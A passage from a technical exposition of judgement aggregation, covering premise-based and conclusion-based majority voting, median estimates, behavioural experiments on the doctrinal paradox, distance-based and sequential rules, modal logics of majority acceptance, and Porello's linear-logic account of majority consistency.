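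Voting on the premises can have an overwhelming advantage in large groups. Whenever x is above 1/2, the jury theorem applies to each premise, so the chance of success tends to 1 as the group grows. But if both premises are true and x is between 0.5 and about 0.707, a large group that votes on the conclusion will almost certainly reject it. The table shows this for members who are right 70 per cent of the time, just below the upper limit. Large majorities also tend to contradict themselves in this range.

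| | 3 members | 11 members | 101 members | 1,001 members |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Premise-based | 0.61 | 0.85 | over 0.99 | over 0.99 |
| Conclusion-based | 0.49 | 0.47 | 0.42 | 0.26 |

If at least one premise is false, both procedures become almost infallible as the group grows.

### Numerical estimates and shared evidence

Dietrich and List also discuss groups that estimate quantities. They replace the majority view with the median estimate, which is the middle one when the estimates are in order. In their example, three experts estimate a country's output per worker, its number of workers, and its gross domestic product (GDP), which is the first quantity multiplied by the second.

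| | Output per worker | Workers | GDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert 1 | €116,000 | 25 million | €2,900 billion |
| Expert 2 | €87,000 | 39 million | €3,393 billion |
| Expert 3 | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,756 billion |
| Median | €106,000 | 26 million | €2,900 billion |

Each expert's figures are consistent, but the medians are not, because €106,000 times 26 million is €2,756 billion, which differs from the median GDP. Averages fail in the same way. One remedy is to treat the first two quantities as premises, take their medians, and deduce a GDP of €2,756 billion.

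Expert 2, who thinks this is too low, could raise it by claiming that output per worker is €120,000. That would raise the median output to €116,000 and the deduced GDP to €3,016 billion, but it would also move the panel's figure for output even further from expert 2's real estimate of €87,000. Nobody can bring the median for a premise closer to their own estimate by misreporting. If an expert's estimate is above the median, reporting a higher figure leaves the median unchanged, and reporting a figure below the median can only lower it. With an average, by contrast, any expert who finds the result too low can raise it by exaggerating.

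The choice of premises is harder to justify when all the quantities affect one another, as they do in a model of the climate or the economy. Dietrich and List warn that the panel's conclusions may then depend on an arbitrary choice.

They also generalise the jury theorem. Suppose that members judge independently and are equally competent, and that on every question each has a better than even chance of not overestimating and a better than even chance of not underestimating. As the group grows, the median then tends towards the truth on every question, and the risk of inconsistency disappears because the true answers are consistent with one another.

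For yes-or-no questions, the theorem requires members to be right more than half the time about the conclusion as well as the premises. Judges who are right about each premise with probability 0.7 don't meet this requirement when both premises are true, since they are right about "p and q" only 49 per cent of the time. The theorem therefore does not apply to majority voting in this case, where a large group is almost certain to contradict itself.

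Independence is also unrealistic, because members of a group often rely on the same evidence, which can mislead them all. Suppose the evidence is sound in 80 per cent of cases, where each judge has a 70 per cent chance of being right, and misleading in the rest, where the chance is only 30 per cent. A single judge is then right 62 per cent of the time and a majority of three judges 67 per cent, but no group, however large, can do better than 80 per cent. Dietrich and List prove a more general result. If members' chance of being right is more often above 50 per cent by any given amount than below it by the same amount, larger groups are at least as reliable as smaller ones, but their reliability usually has a limit below 100 per cent. This limit applies to each premise, so large groups that vote on the premises are nearly certain to be right only if it is also true that the members' evidence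 never misleads them.

### Which procedure people prefer

In *How Do Individuals Solve the Doctrinal Paradox in Collective Decisions?*, the psychologist Bonnefon (2007) asked 1,092 people how a committee should vote. In the scenario, a company's seven administrators had to decide whether an employee was both young and trilingual, as a new position required. Four thought the employee was young and four thought the employee was trilingual, but only two thought both. Participants read descriptions of voting on the reasons and voting on the conclusion, then rated their preference on a scale from 1 to 5.

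Bonnefon varied two features of the story. Either everyone coveted the position or nobody wanted it, and for some participants the second criterion was long experience managing a team, which young people seldom have. The table gives the share who preferred voting on the premises, meaning they chose 4 or 5 on the scale.

| | Young and trilingual | Young and experienced |
|---|---|---|
| Unwanted position | 35% | 42% |
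| Coveted position | 50% | 52% |

Support for voting on the premises was higher when it gave the employee a good job than when it imposed a bad one, and slightly higher when the two criteria rarely went together. Simplicity had the strongest influence. Participants generally found voting on the conclusion simpler, and those who did tended to prefer it.

Bonnefon (2009) followed this up in *Behavioral evidence for framing effects in the resolution of the doctrinal paradox*, testing whether the same person would switch procedures. In the first experiment, 260 people decided whether an employee was "competent and motivated", given seven experts' votes in the same pattern as before. After two short unrelated tasks, they saw the same pattern of votes with the words "incompetent and unmotivated". The answer that follows from voting on the premises was given by 61 per cent when the words were positive,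 but by only 45 per cent when they were negative. In a second experiment, with 244 other people and "or" instead of "and", 57 per cent gave the conclusion-based answer when the words were positive and 44 per cent when they were negative.

In all four cases, a majority of 55 to 61 per cent chose the answer kinder to the employee. Bonnefon suggests that people may choose whichever procedure is less likely to make the mistake that worries them most. For "competent and motivated", that mistake might be wrongly denying someone credit, which voting on the premises makes less likely. The experiments don't show whether people reason this way or simply react to the wording, and every participant saw the positive version first.

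These findings are about outsiders judging an imaginary committee, so they don't show what members of a real court would choose, but they do suggest that many people lack a settled view of which procedure is fairer. Some may not understand the choice. Bonnefon (2011), in *The Doctrinal Paradox, a New Challenge for Behavioral Psychologists*, reports that many people in pilot studies could not apply the premise-based procedure correctly. The article also describes jury research that favours starting with the reasons. Juries that discussed the evidence before the verdict worked more carefully and were more satisfied. In an experiment with mock juries, this order also made members who disagreed with the final decision more satisfied with it. But these studies concern the order of discussion, and a jury that discusses the evidence first can still hold a single vote on the verdict.

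### Voting in sequence

A group can also avoid contradictions without dividing its agenda into premises and a conclusion. In the *sequential majority procedure*, which Nagai and Ono attribute to Peleg and Zamir, the group considers questions in a fixed order. If its earlier decisions imply an answer to a question, it adopts that answer. Otherwise, it takes a majority vote.

In the standard profile, the court decides the first two questions by majority vote, and those answers determine the third. If it starts with p and q, it accepts both and must then accept p ∧ q. If it starts with p and p ∧ q, it accepts p, rejects p ∧ q, and must then reject q. The court therefore always overrules the majority on the last question.

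| Last question | Court's judgement set | Judge who agrees |
|---|---|---|
| p ∧ q | {p, q, p ∧ q} | judge 1 |
| q | {p, ¬q, ¬(p ∧ q)} | judge 2 |
| p | {¬p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)} | judge 3 |

If the judges vote on the premises first, the sequential procedure gives the same result as the premise-based one. It violates independence in the same way, since the answer to a later question can depend on the votes on earlier ones. A chair who knows the judges' opinions and sets the order of the votes can also obtain any of the three verdicts, even if every judge votes sincerely.

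A group can limit this power by following an order that nobody chose for its effect, such as the order in which questions arise. The political party that voted to cut taxes in January and raise defence spending in June would then have to cut other spending in September, even if most members opposed doing so. This keeps the party consistent, but the earlier decisions bind it only because they came first.

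### Choosing the closest consistent verdict

A group can also consider all the consistent judgement sets and choose the one closest to its members' views, without giving any question priority. The usual measure, the *Hamming distance*, is the number of questions on which two judgement sets differ. For each consistent set, the group adds up the distances to the members' judgement sets, then picks the set with the lowest total. For the standard profile, the distances are as follows.

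| Candidate | Judge 1 | Judge 2 | Judge 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| {p, q, p ∧ q} | 0 | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| {p, ¬q, ¬(p ∧ q)} | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| {¬p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)} | 2 | 2 | 0 | 4 |
| {¬p, ¬q, ¬(p ∧ q)} | 3 | 1 | 1 | 5 |

The majority verdict {p, q, ¬(p ∧ q)} has a total of only 3, but it is inconsistent and so not a candidate. The majority verdict always has the lowest possible total, because siding with the majority on each question minimises the number of members who disagree. A group that uses this rule therefore departs from the majority verdict only when that verdict is inconsistent. In the standard profile, however, the rule produces a three-way tie between the judges' own judgement sets, so the court needs another way to choose.

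The rule comes from *belief merging*, a branch of computer science that combines conflicting information from several sources, such as databases. Researchers in that field also combine the distances in other ways, which can change the result. *An Introduction to Belief Merging and its Links with Judgment Aggregation* (Everaere, Konieczny and Marquis, 2017) gives an example in which one candidate is at distances 3, 0 and 0 from three members and another is at distances 2, 1 and 0. Both totals are 3, but if the group squares the distances before adding them, the totals become 9 and 5, and the second candidate wins because it spreads the disagreement more evenly. Squaring would not break the court's tie, since each of the three leading candidates has the same distances in a different order.

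A different measure of distance would break the tie. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Duddy and Piggins object that the Hamming distance counts some disagreements twice. If two judges both accept q but disagree about p, they must also disagree about p ∧ q. The Hamming distance between them is then 2, although their only real disagreement is about p. Duddy and Piggins propose counting the smallest number of logically coherent changes needed to turn one judgement set into the other.

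On this measure, judge 1 is at distance 1 from each of the other judges, because a change of mind about one premise would bring them into agreement. Judges 2 and 3 disagree about both premises, so the distance between them is 2. The total distance from the three judges is 2 for judge 1's judgements, 3 for judge 2's, 3 for judge 3's, and 4 for the set that rejects everything. Judge 1's total is the smallest, so the court adopts judge 1's view and finds the defendant liable, as it would if it voted on the premises.

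## Classical logics with an operator for majority acceptance

The procedures in the previous section avoid contradiction by overruling a majority or leaving some questions open. A logician who only wants to reason about what majorities think can describe their verdicts without changing them. Let Mφ mean "more than half the members accept φ". In the standard profile, Mp, Mq and M¬(p ∧ q) are all true, although p, q and ¬(p ∧ q) cannot all be true. This is consistent, just as it can be true that one witness testified to rain and another to sunshine.

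This approach keeps classical logic, whereas Porello replaces it with linear logic. Each member's judgements obey classical logic, and so do statements about the majority, so Mp and ¬Mp cannot both be true. But the propositions that a majority accepts may be inconsistent with one another.

### Which principles hold

Suppose every member has a complete and consistent set of judgements on all the sentences built from a few basic propositions. Some principles about M then follow from how majorities overlap.

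If φ entails ψ, then Mφ entails Mψ. Everyone who accepts φ also accepts ψ, so ψ gets at least as many votes. This principle is called *monotonicity*.

As before, Mφ and M¬φ are never both true, and in a group with an odd number of members one of them always is. With monotonicity, Mφ and Mψ are also never both true when φ and ψ are incompatible. In that case φ entails ¬ψ, so Mφ implies M¬ψ, which excludes Mψ.

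However, Mφ and Mψ do not entail M(φ ∧ ψ), as the standard profile shows. Modus ponens also fails for majority acceptance. In List's budget deficit example, majorities accept p and "if p then q" but reject q.

### Judges as possible worlds

A modal operator, such as "necessarily", is *normal* if it behaves like truth at every accessible possible world. If φ and ψ are each true at all these worlds, then so is "φ and ψ". Every normal operator therefore allows two accepted propositions to be combined into one, and M is non-normal because it does not allow this.

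*Neighbourhood semantics* gives truth conditions for such operators. Each world has a list of sets of worlds, called its neighbourhoods, and the operator applied to φ is true at a world if the set of worlds where φ is true is on that world's list. To interpret M, we treat each judge as a world where the propositions that judge accepts are true, and we list every set that contains more than half the judges. For a court of three, the list is {1, 2}, {1, 3}, {2, 3} and {1, 2, 3}. In the standard profile, p is true at judges 1 and 2, and q at judges 1 and 3. Both sets are on the list, so Mp and Mq are true. "p and q" is true only at judge 1, and {1} is not on the list, so M(p and q) is false.

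The sets on the list are the winning coalitions from the proof of the dictatorship theorem, and each principle about M corresponds to a property of the list. Monotonicity holds because adding members to a set on the list always gives another set on the list. Mφ and M¬φ exclude each other because the list never contains two sets that divide the group between them. In a group with an odd number of members, one of Mφ and M¬φ is true because the list contains one of the two sets in every such division. Combination would also require the list to contain the overlap of any two of its sets. In a finite group, a list with all four properties consists of the sets that contain one particular member, who is a dictator.

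### Why the principles must count votes

Majority rule is not the only rule that satisfies the principles that hold for M. If M meant "everyone accepts", it would still be monotonic, and Mφ and M¬φ would still exclude each other. Requiring an answer to every question, as an odd group's majority gives, excludes unanimity but not the following rule. A group of seven accepts a proposition if everyone in at least one of these trios accepts it:

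{1, 2, 4}, {2, 3, 5}, {3, 4, 6}, {4, 5, 7}, {1, 5, 6}, {2, 6, 7}, {1, 3, 7}.

The trios are the lines of the Fano plane, a geometry with seven points. The rule is monotonic because adding supporters never removes a trio from a side. Any two trios share a member, so the group never accepts both φ and ¬φ. The group also always accepts one of them. If the smaller side in a vote isn't a trio, its members, of whom there are at most three, belong to at most six trios between them, so the seventh trio lies entirely on the other side.

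But three members can outvote four under this rule. It isn't a majority rule even if some members can have more votes than others. If each of the seven trios held more than half the votes, their totals would add up to more than three and a half times the number of votes. They add up to only three times that number, because each member belongs to exactly three trios.

To exclude such rules, a logic needs principles that reflect how many people accept a proposition. Pacuit and Salame introduced a majority logic of this kind in 2004, and Salame (2006), in *Majority Logic and majority spaces in contrast with Ultrafilters*, gives a detailed account of it. Its operators count accessible worlds, which can again stand for members of a group. For each number n, the formula ◇ₙφ means that more than n members accept φ. Wφ means that at least half do, and Mφ is short for ¬W¬φ. One of the axioms is

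Wφ ∧ Wψ ∧ ◇ₙ(¬φ ∧ ¬ψ) → ◇ₙ(φ ∧ ψ).

Salame illustrates it with ten friends choosing a restaurant. Five like Italian food, five like Indian food, and more than three like neither, so more than three must like both. If four like neither, for example, the other six must include five who like Italian and five who like Indian, so at least four like both. A companion axiom covers the case where more than half accept one of the propositions, and guarantees that those who accept both outnumber those who accept neither. In the standard profile, one judge accepts both p and q and nobody rejects both.

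If a group has exactly n members, one can prove from these axioms that Mφ is equivalent to φ having more than n/2 supporters. In a group of seven this means at least four supporters, which excludes the rule based on trios. But the counting operators cannot replace M altogether, because the number of votes needed depends on the size of the group, and M can be used without fixing that size.

The main result is that the axioms are sound and complete, meaning they prove exactly the formulas that are true in every model. Some models are infinite, and "at least half" has no obvious meaning there. It isn't clear, for instance, whether the even numbers make up at least half of the natural numbers. Salame therefore allows any choice of "weak majorities" that meets three conditions. For any set and its complement, at least one of them must qualify. Two sets that don't overlap may both qualify only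 if together they cover the whole group. And a set that qualifies must still qualify if we replace finitely many of its members with at least as many new ones.

Salame calls M a normal operator, but the proof given establishes only monotonicity. M is not normal by the usual definition, which requires combination.

### A limited form of combination

Peter Schotch and Raymond Jennings developed *weakly aggregative modal logics*, which do not allow two accepted propositions to be combined but do allow a weaker inference. Liu, Wang and Ding (2018), in *Weakly Aggregative Modal Logic*, explain the idea with a dinner party for married couples. Every couple includes a logician, and every couple includes someone Chinese. It doesn't follow that every couple includes a Chinese logician, because one spouse may be the logician and the other Chinese. But if every couple also includes someone who likes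 spicy food, then someone in every couple has at least two of the three properties, because there are three properties and only two people to have them.

These logics use the ordinary language of modal logic. If □φ means "every couple includes someone with property φ", the principle is

□p ∧ □q ∧ □r → □((p ∧ q) ∨ (p ∧ r) ∨ (q ∧ r)).

Liu and colleagues call it K₂. For groups of n people instead of couples, the premises of the corresponding principle Kₙ involve n + 1 properties, and its conclusion is that every group includes someone with at least two of them. K₁ is the full combination principle.

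K₂ holds for majorities in a court of three. A majority accepts φ exactly when every pair of judges includes someone who accepts it, because otherwise two judges would reject it. The three pairs of judges can therefore serve as the couples. If p, q and r each have a majority, a majority of the judges accept at least two of these propositions. In the standard profile, with ¬(p ∧ q) as r, all three judges do.

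With five judges, K₂ fails. Suppose two judges accept p, q and r, a third accepts only p, a fourth only q, and a fifth only r. Each proposition has three votes, but only two judges accept more than one of them. A majority of five accepts φ exactly when every trio of judges includes a supporter, so the principle that holds is K₃, which needs four propositions. In general, a group of 2m + 1 members satisfies Kₘ₊₁ but not Kₘ. In a group of 101, 52 propositions would each need a majority before one could infer that most members accept at least two of them. Therefore, no single principle of this kind holds for majorities in groups of every size.

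The main result about these logics is that Kₙ, monotonicity and the acceptance of all logical truths are together complete for the semantics based on groups of n, for each n. According to Liu and colleagues, this was an open problem for more than a decade until Apostoli and Brown solved it. The result does not characterise majority voting, even for three judges, because □φ and □¬φ can both be true in this semantics, which is impossible for majorities. For example, a couple may consist of a logician and a non-logician.

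Schotch and Jennings also used the idea to reason from inconsistent premises. They define a set of premises as *2-forcing* a conclusion if, however one divides the premises into two parts, at least one part entails the conclusion in classical logic. The premises p, q and ¬(p ∧ q) do not 2-force p ∧ q, because one can put p in one part and both q and ¬(p ∧ q) in the other.

If the majority views of three judges 2-force a conclusion, then a majority of the judges accepts it. For any two of the judges, each majority view has the support of at least one, so the views can be divided into two parts, one accepted by the first judge and the other by the second. Since the conclusion is 2-forced, one of these parts entails it, and the judge who accepts that part also accepts the conclusion. Every pair of judges therefore includes one who accepts the conclusion, so at least two of the three accept it.

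### Which verdicts a majority vote could have produced

Suppose someone sees only the list of propositions that a group has accepted, and wants to know whether the group could have reached it by majority vote. Pauly (2007), in *Axiomatizing collective judgment sets in a minimal logical language*, answers this question in a very sparse language. Its formulas consist of statements of the form "the group accepts α", where α is an ordinary sentence, joined by "not", "and" and other connectives. The language has no counting operators and no way to refer to particular members or coalitions. Pauly writes the operator as □, but under majority voting it has the same meaning as M. A sample formula is

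M(p ∧ q) → (Mp ∧ Mq),

which means that whenever the conclusion-based procedure yields a "yes" to "p and q", the premise-based procedure does too. The reverse formula fails for majorities but holds for a group that requires unanimity. The table compares majority voting with unanimity and with the verdicts of a dictator.

| | Majority | Unanimity | Dictator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accepts whatever follows from a single accepted proposition | yes | yes | yes |
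| Never accepts both φ and ¬φ | yes | yes | yes |
| Always accepts φ or ¬φ | unless there is a tie | no | yes |
| Accepts "φ and ψ" if it accepts φ and accepts ψ | no | yes | yes |

Pauly proves that the four principles fully describe the verdicts of a dictator. The first, second and fourth, plus the condition that the group accepts all logical truths, fully describe unanimity. The two principles that always hold for majorities do not fully describe them, so Pauly adds one about trading supporters.

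The rule based on trios violates this principle. Suppose the seven members all hold different opinions, so that for any set of members there is a proposition that exactly those members accept. The group accepts a proposition supported by the trio 1, 2 and 4, and another supported by the trio 3, 4 and 6. Swapping members 2 and 3 between these sets gives a proposition supported by 1, 3 and 4 and another supported by 2, 4 and 6. Neither of the new sets is a trio, so the group rejects both propositions. Majority voting cannot produce this result, even with several people holding each opinion. The two pairs of propositions have the same total number of votes, so if both propositions in the first pair have more than half the votes, at least one in the second pair must as well.

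Pauly's principle generalises this to two lists of k propositions, for any k. Suppose that every possible opinion accepts equally many propositions from each list. If each proposition on the first list has at least half the votes and each on the second has at most half, then all of them are exactly tied. The principle relies on counting but needs no number operators, because one can determine by logic alone whether an opinion accepts equally many propositions from each list, without knowing how many members hold it. "At least half" is also expressible, because φ has at least half the votes exactly when M¬φ is false.

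The main theorem is that a list of accepted propositions satisfies these principles if and only if some finite group could have produced it by majority vote. The harder half of the proof constructs the group. It uses William Zwicker's theorem that, if the trading principle holds, one can give each possible opinion a weight so that the accepted propositions are exactly those whose supporters have more than half the total weight. Scaling these weights up to whole numbers gives the number of people who hold each opinion. The group may have to be very large, and the theorem sets no limit on its size.

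The theorem concerns single outcomes, unlike the impossibility theorems, which concern rules. Pauly notes, for example, that any complete, consistent and deductively closed list of verdicts could have come from a dictator. This is because one person could hold exactly those views. But the group need not have had a dictator, since a majority vote can produce the same list when the voters agree closely enough.

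The trading principle is an infinite family of axioms, one for each pair of lists. Later work on a similar problem suggests that this is unavoidable. In *The Measurable Majority*, Moss and Pedersen (2026) ask when a given set of majority coalitions can be explained by assigning weights to the members, and they find a coherence condition that is met exactly when such weights exist. In a second paper, *Measurable Majorities Are Not Finitely Axiomatizable* (2026), they prove that no finite list of axioms in their language characterises these majorities. They do so by constructing, for every k from 1 upwards, a case in which the shortest violation of the condition has length exactly 2k + 2, so a test that stops at any fixed length will miss some violations.

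### A logic in which the paradox is a theorem

Ågotnes, van der Hoek and Wooldridge (2007), in *Reasoning about Judgment and Preference Aggregation*, take the voting rule itself as the subject, where Pauly starts from its results. They published a longer account of their *judgement aggregation logic* in 2011. A formula in this logic is true or false relative to a rule, a profile and one proposition on the agenda, which they describe as being "on the table". The symbol 1 means that member 1 accepts the proposition on the table, 2 that member 2 does, and so on, while σ means that the group accepts it. For three members, the formula for majority rule is

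σ ↔ ((1 ∧ 2) ∨ (1 ∧ 3) ∨ (2 ∧ 3)).

Two further operators mean "in every profile" and "for every proposition on the agenda". With them, the language can express general conditions on rules, such as independence, the absence of a dictator, and unanimity. Unanimity is the condition that, in every profile and for every proposition, if 1, 2 and 3 then σ.

The logic covers only rules that always give complete and consistent judgement sets. Ågotnes and colleagues show that, when there are at least three members and the agenda contains p, q and "if p then q", it is a theorem of the logic that the formula for majority rule is false of some proposition on the agenda in some profile. The proof uses the same pattern of votes as the budget example. With those votes, a rule that always agreed with the majority would accept p and the conditional but reject q, which no rule covered by the logic can do.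 In Pauly's language, by contrast, the discursive dilemma is a set of statements that are all true of a particular vote.

The main result is a complete list of axioms for any finite agenda, so that every formula true of all these rules has a formal proof. If the agenda consists of comparisons between options, Arrow's theorem is one such formula. Stating the theorem requires saying that there are more than two options, but the language has no symbol for the number of options. Ågotnes and colleagues instead use the condition that in some profile members 1 and 2 agree about one comparison and disagree about another. This is impossible with two options, because two people who agree on which is better agree on every comparison.

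They infer from completeness that Arrow's theorem has a formal proof, but they do not write it out. The inference relies on the theorem already being known, which shows that the formula is true of every rule. They do write out a 23-line formal proof of a much simpler fact, that any two members can both accept some proposition in some profile.

The logic's expressive power also makes its formulas harder to check. Checking whether a formula is true of a given rule may require considering every possible profile, and the number of profiles grows exponentially with the size of the agenda. Ågotnes and colleagues prove that when the rule is represented by a short program, this task is at least as hard as any problem in NP, even for formulas that only assert that a profile of a certain kind exists.

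## Linear logic and the consistency of majority verdicts

The operator M represents what majorities accept but does not make their verdicts any more consistent. In the standard profile, the court's views are still p, q and ¬(p ∧ q), which are jointly inconsistent in classical logic. Daniele Porello asks whether majority verdicts always satisfy some other reasonable notion of consistency. In *Logics for collective reasoning* (2014), Porello argues that fair voting procedures conflict with coherence as classical logic defines it, and that a group might reason by a different logic. The group could then keep majority rule, which is simple and familiar, and change the standard for judging the results.

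Porello finds such a standard in linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987. Linear logic drops two rules about premises that people use in classical reasoning, usually without noticing. Without these rules, "and" corresponds to two different connectives, and the contradiction in the standard profile depends on treating them as one.

### Sequents, weakening and contraction

Linear logic is easiest to explain with *sequents*. The sequent Γ ⊢ φ means that φ follows from the premises in Γ. If nothing is to the right of ⊢, as in p, ¬p ⊢, the premises yield a contradiction. One can therefore show that a judgement set is inconsistent by proving a sequent with members of the set on the left and nothing on the right. In classical logic, a sequent with several formulas on the right means that the premises entail that at least one of those formulas is true.

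Every proof begins with sequents of the form φ ⊢ φ and derives others from them by rules. The rules for negation move a formula from one side to the other:

- from Γ ⊢ φ, infer Γ, ¬φ ⊢
- from Γ, φ ⊢, infer Γ ⊢ ¬φ

Applying the first rule to φ ⊢ φ gives φ, ¬φ ⊢, so a proposition and its negation yield a contradiction in linear logic too. Another rule, called *cut*, joins two proofs. From Γ ⊢ φ and Δ, φ ⊢ ψ, we can infer Γ, Δ ⊢ ψ.

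Classical logic also has rules for changing the list of premises. *Weakening* lets us add premises to a valid inference without making it invalid: from Γ ⊢ φ, infer Γ, ψ ⊢ φ. *Contraction* lets us remove duplicate copies of a premise: from Γ, ψ, ψ ⊢ φ, infer Γ, ψ ⊢ φ.

Both rules seem obvious if the premises are facts, since a fact can be used repeatedly or not at all. They are less plausible if the premises are resources. Porello gives the example of a coffee that costs one euro. Let e mean "I have one euro" and c "I have a coffee", and suppose that e ⊢ c. With contraction, it would follow from e alone that I have the coffee and still have the euro. Linear logic blocks this inference by dropping contraction. It also drops weakening, so a proof must use every premise. The number of copies of a premise therefore matters, but the order of the premises does not.

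### Two kinds of conjunction

Linear logic has two conjunctions, which correspond to two natural ways of proving a conjunction. We prove the additive conjunction φ & ψ by deriving both parts from the same premises, and the multiplicative conjunction φ ⊗ ψ by deriving each part from its own premises and then combining those premises.

| | To prove the conjunction | To use it as a premise |
|---|---|---|
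| φ & ψ | from Γ ⊢ φ and Γ ⊢ ψ, infer Γ ⊢ φ & ψ | from Γ, φ ⊢ χ or from Γ, ψ ⊢ χ, infer Γ, φ & ψ ⊢ χ |
| φ ⊗ ψ | from Γ ⊢ φ and Δ ⊢ ψ, infer Γ, Δ ⊢ φ ⊗ ψ | from Γ, φ, ψ ⊢ χ, infer Γ, φ ⊗ ψ ⊢ χ |

In the café example, e ⊢ e and e ⊢ c give e ⊢ e & c. With one euro, I can choose to keep it or buy a coffee. The multiplicative rule gives e, e ⊢ e ⊗ c, because having both a euro and a coffee takes two euros.

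The two conjunctions are equivalent in classical logic, because weakening and contraction make each follow from the other. Weakening turns p ⊢ p into p, q ⊢ p, and q ⊢ q into p, q ⊢ q. Since the premises are now the same, p, q ⊢ p & q, and hence p ⊗ q ⊢ p & q. For the other direction, p & q ⊢ p and p & q ⊢ q give p & q, p & q ⊢ p ⊗ q, which contraction reduces to p & q ⊢ p ⊗ q.

Disjunction splits in the same way, but only the additive disjunction, φ ⊕ ψ, matters for Porello's theorem. It follows from either φ or ψ alone. To derive a conclusion from φ ⊕ ψ and some further premises, one must derive it both from φ with those premises and from ψ with the same premises.

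### Where the contradiction comes from

To show that p, q and ¬(p ∧ q) contradict one another, one has to prove "p and q" from p and q. If "and" is the additive conjunction, the proof needs weakening twice:

1. p ⊢ p
2. p, q ⊢ p (by weakening)
3. q ⊢ q
4. p, q ⊢ q (by weakening)
5. p, q ⊢ p & q (from 2 and 4)
6. p, q, ¬(p & q) ⊢ (by negation)

Without weakening, lines 2 and 4 are not provable, because each leaves a premise unused. The two premises then yield only the multiplicative conjunction p ⊗ q, because p ⊢ p and q ⊢ q give p, q ⊢ p ⊗ q. This does not contradict ¬(p & q), so the proof of the contradiction fails.

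Porello, in *A Proof-Theoretical View of Collective Rationality* (2013), connects these rules with voting by using the judges themselves as premises. Each proposition that the court accepts enters the proof with its supporters on the left. The standard profile gives three such sequents:

- {1, 2} ⊢ p
- {1, 3} ⊢ q
- {2, 3} ⊢ ¬(p & q)

With weakening, one can add judge 3, who rejects p, to the premises for p, and judge 2, who rejects q, to the premises for q. This gives {1, 2, 3} ⊢ p and {1, 2, 3} ⊢ q, and therefore {1, 2, 3} ⊢ p & q, which contradicts the third sequent. The proof creates a single coalition behind both propositions by adding a dissenting judge to each majority.

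Without weakening, the first two sequents yield only {1, 2}, {1, 3} ⊢ p ⊗ q. Judge 1 appears twice, as a member of both majorities. On Porello's interpretation, p & q requires a single majority that supports both parts, whereas p ⊗ q allows a different majority for each. The standard profile has the two majorities needed for p ⊗ q but no single majority for p & q.

Dropping weakening does not prevent the contradiction if the court's third verdict is ¬(p ⊗ q), because p, q ⊢ p ⊗ q needs no weakening. Porello therefore has to justify reading the verdict as ¬(p & q). The justification is that judges 2 and 3 each considered whether p and q were both true and answered no. They assessed the conjunction individually, so a majority for it would have to consist of judges who accept both parts. On this view, additive formulas represent conclusions that the members reached for themselves, while multiplicative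 formulas combine propositions that the group has already accepted.

### The consistency theorem

Porello extends this treatment to every agenda by translating the majority's verdict into additive formulas. The translation leaves simple propositions and negation as they are, and replaces ∧ with & and ∨ with ⊕. A conditional "if φ then ψ" becomes ¬φ ⊕ ψ. *Additive linear logic* is the part of linear logic that contains only the connectives ¬, & and ⊕, with their rules.

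Suppose a group has an odd number n of members, at least three, and accepts a proposition when at least (n + 1)/2 of them do. Suppose also that each member's judgement set is complete and consistent in classical logic, and that the agenda contains no logical truths or contradictions. By the theorem, the translated verdict is then always complete and consistent in additive linear logic.

Without weakening, adding an irrelevant formula to a set can stop it from yielding a contradiction. The sequent p, ¬p ⊢ is provable, but p, ¬p, q ⊢ is not, since q would go unused. A group could then hide any contradiction by also voting on something unrelated. Porello therefore requires *robust consistency*, meaning that neither the set nor any part of it yields a contradiction. The theorem holds in this stricter sense.

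The proof relies on a fact about additive linear logic that Hughes and van Glabbeek (2005) point out in *Proof Nets for Unit-Free Multiplicative-Additive Linear Logic*. Every provable sequent contains exactly two formulas, counting both sides. One can check this rule by rule:

- The starting sequents, φ ⊢ φ, contain two formulas.
- The rules for negation move a formula to the other side, so the total stays the same.
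- The rules for & and ⊕ replace a formula with a longer one. When they join two proofs, the proofs must share their remaining formula, so the result again has two.
- Cut joins two sequents of two formulas each and removes one formula from each, which leaves two.

By contrast, the multiplicative rule combines p ⊢ p and q ⊢ q into a sequent with three formulas, p, q ⊢ p ⊗ q. Weakening adds a formula and contraction removes one. The count also holds only if the language has no symbols for "true" and "false", because the rules for those symbols allow any number of extra formulas. Heijltjes, Hughes and Straßburger (2018), in *Proof nets for first-order additive linear logic*, define an additive sequent as a pair of formulas.

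The rest of the proof is short.

1. Suppose that some part of the translated verdict yields a contradiction. The sequent with that part on the left and nothing on the right is then provable, so that part consists of exactly two propositions, φ and ψ.
2. Each of the two has a majority, and any two majorities share a member, so someone accepts both.
3. Classical logic includes all the additive rules, with & read as "and" and ⊕ as "or". Any contradiction that additive logic can prove is therefore also a contradiction in classical logic.
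4. The member who accepts both φ and ψ is therefore inconsistent in classical logic, contrary to the assumption.

The verdict is complete, as majority verdicts in odd-sized groups always are. It is also deductively closed by the new standard, because an additive proof can use only one premise, and its conclusion therefore has at least as many supporters as that premise.

Steps 2 and 4 repeat the argument that majority rule is consistent on agendas with the median property. In additive linear logic, every agenda in effect has that property, because no minimally inconsistent set has more than two members.

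The theorem is compatible with List and Pettit's impossibility theorem. Majority rule still treats all members and all propositions alike and accepts every profile, and its verdicts can still be inconsistent in classical logic. Porello keeps all the conditions on the voting rule and relaxes the standard of consistency only for the group, so the members must still be classically consistent. The guarantee would fail if the members reasoned in additive logic and the group in classical logic, because each judge could then accept p, q and ¬(p & q), and the court would accept them too.

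Porello also checks which of the two missing rules matters. If weakening is added back to additive linear logic, the standard profile produces a contradiction again, by the six-line proof above. Majority verdicts remain consistent if only contraction is added back, because contraction can shorten a sequent but never lengthen it. This result identifies weakening as the source of the inconsistency more precisely than the comparison with classical logic, which has both rules.

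### Is this notion of consistency too weak?

A majority verdict never contains two propositions that contradict each other, and this was clear before anyone applied linear logic to voting. The contradictions that majority voting produces always involve three or more propositions, and additive linear logic cannot express a contradiction of that size. One may therefore object that the theorem merely restates what majorities already guarantee, and that their verdicts count as consistent only because the logic leaves out the contradictions they can contain.

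Porello accepts much of the premise. He says that additive consistency is weaker than classical consistency and that it "tightly corresponds to the median property".

The objection can go further, because some contradictions between just two propositions also do not hold in additive linear logic. Suppose the propositions are "p, and if p then q" and ¬q. Nobody who reasons classically can accept both, so they never both win a majority. In additive logic, the first becomes p & (¬p ⊕ q), and using an additive conjunction as a premise requires choosing one of its parts. But q follows neither from p alone nor from ¬p ⊕ q alone, so p & (¬p ⊕ q) and ¬q are not contradictory in additive logic. Even p & ¬p is not contradictory by itself, because the sequent p & ¬p ⊢ would contain only one formula.

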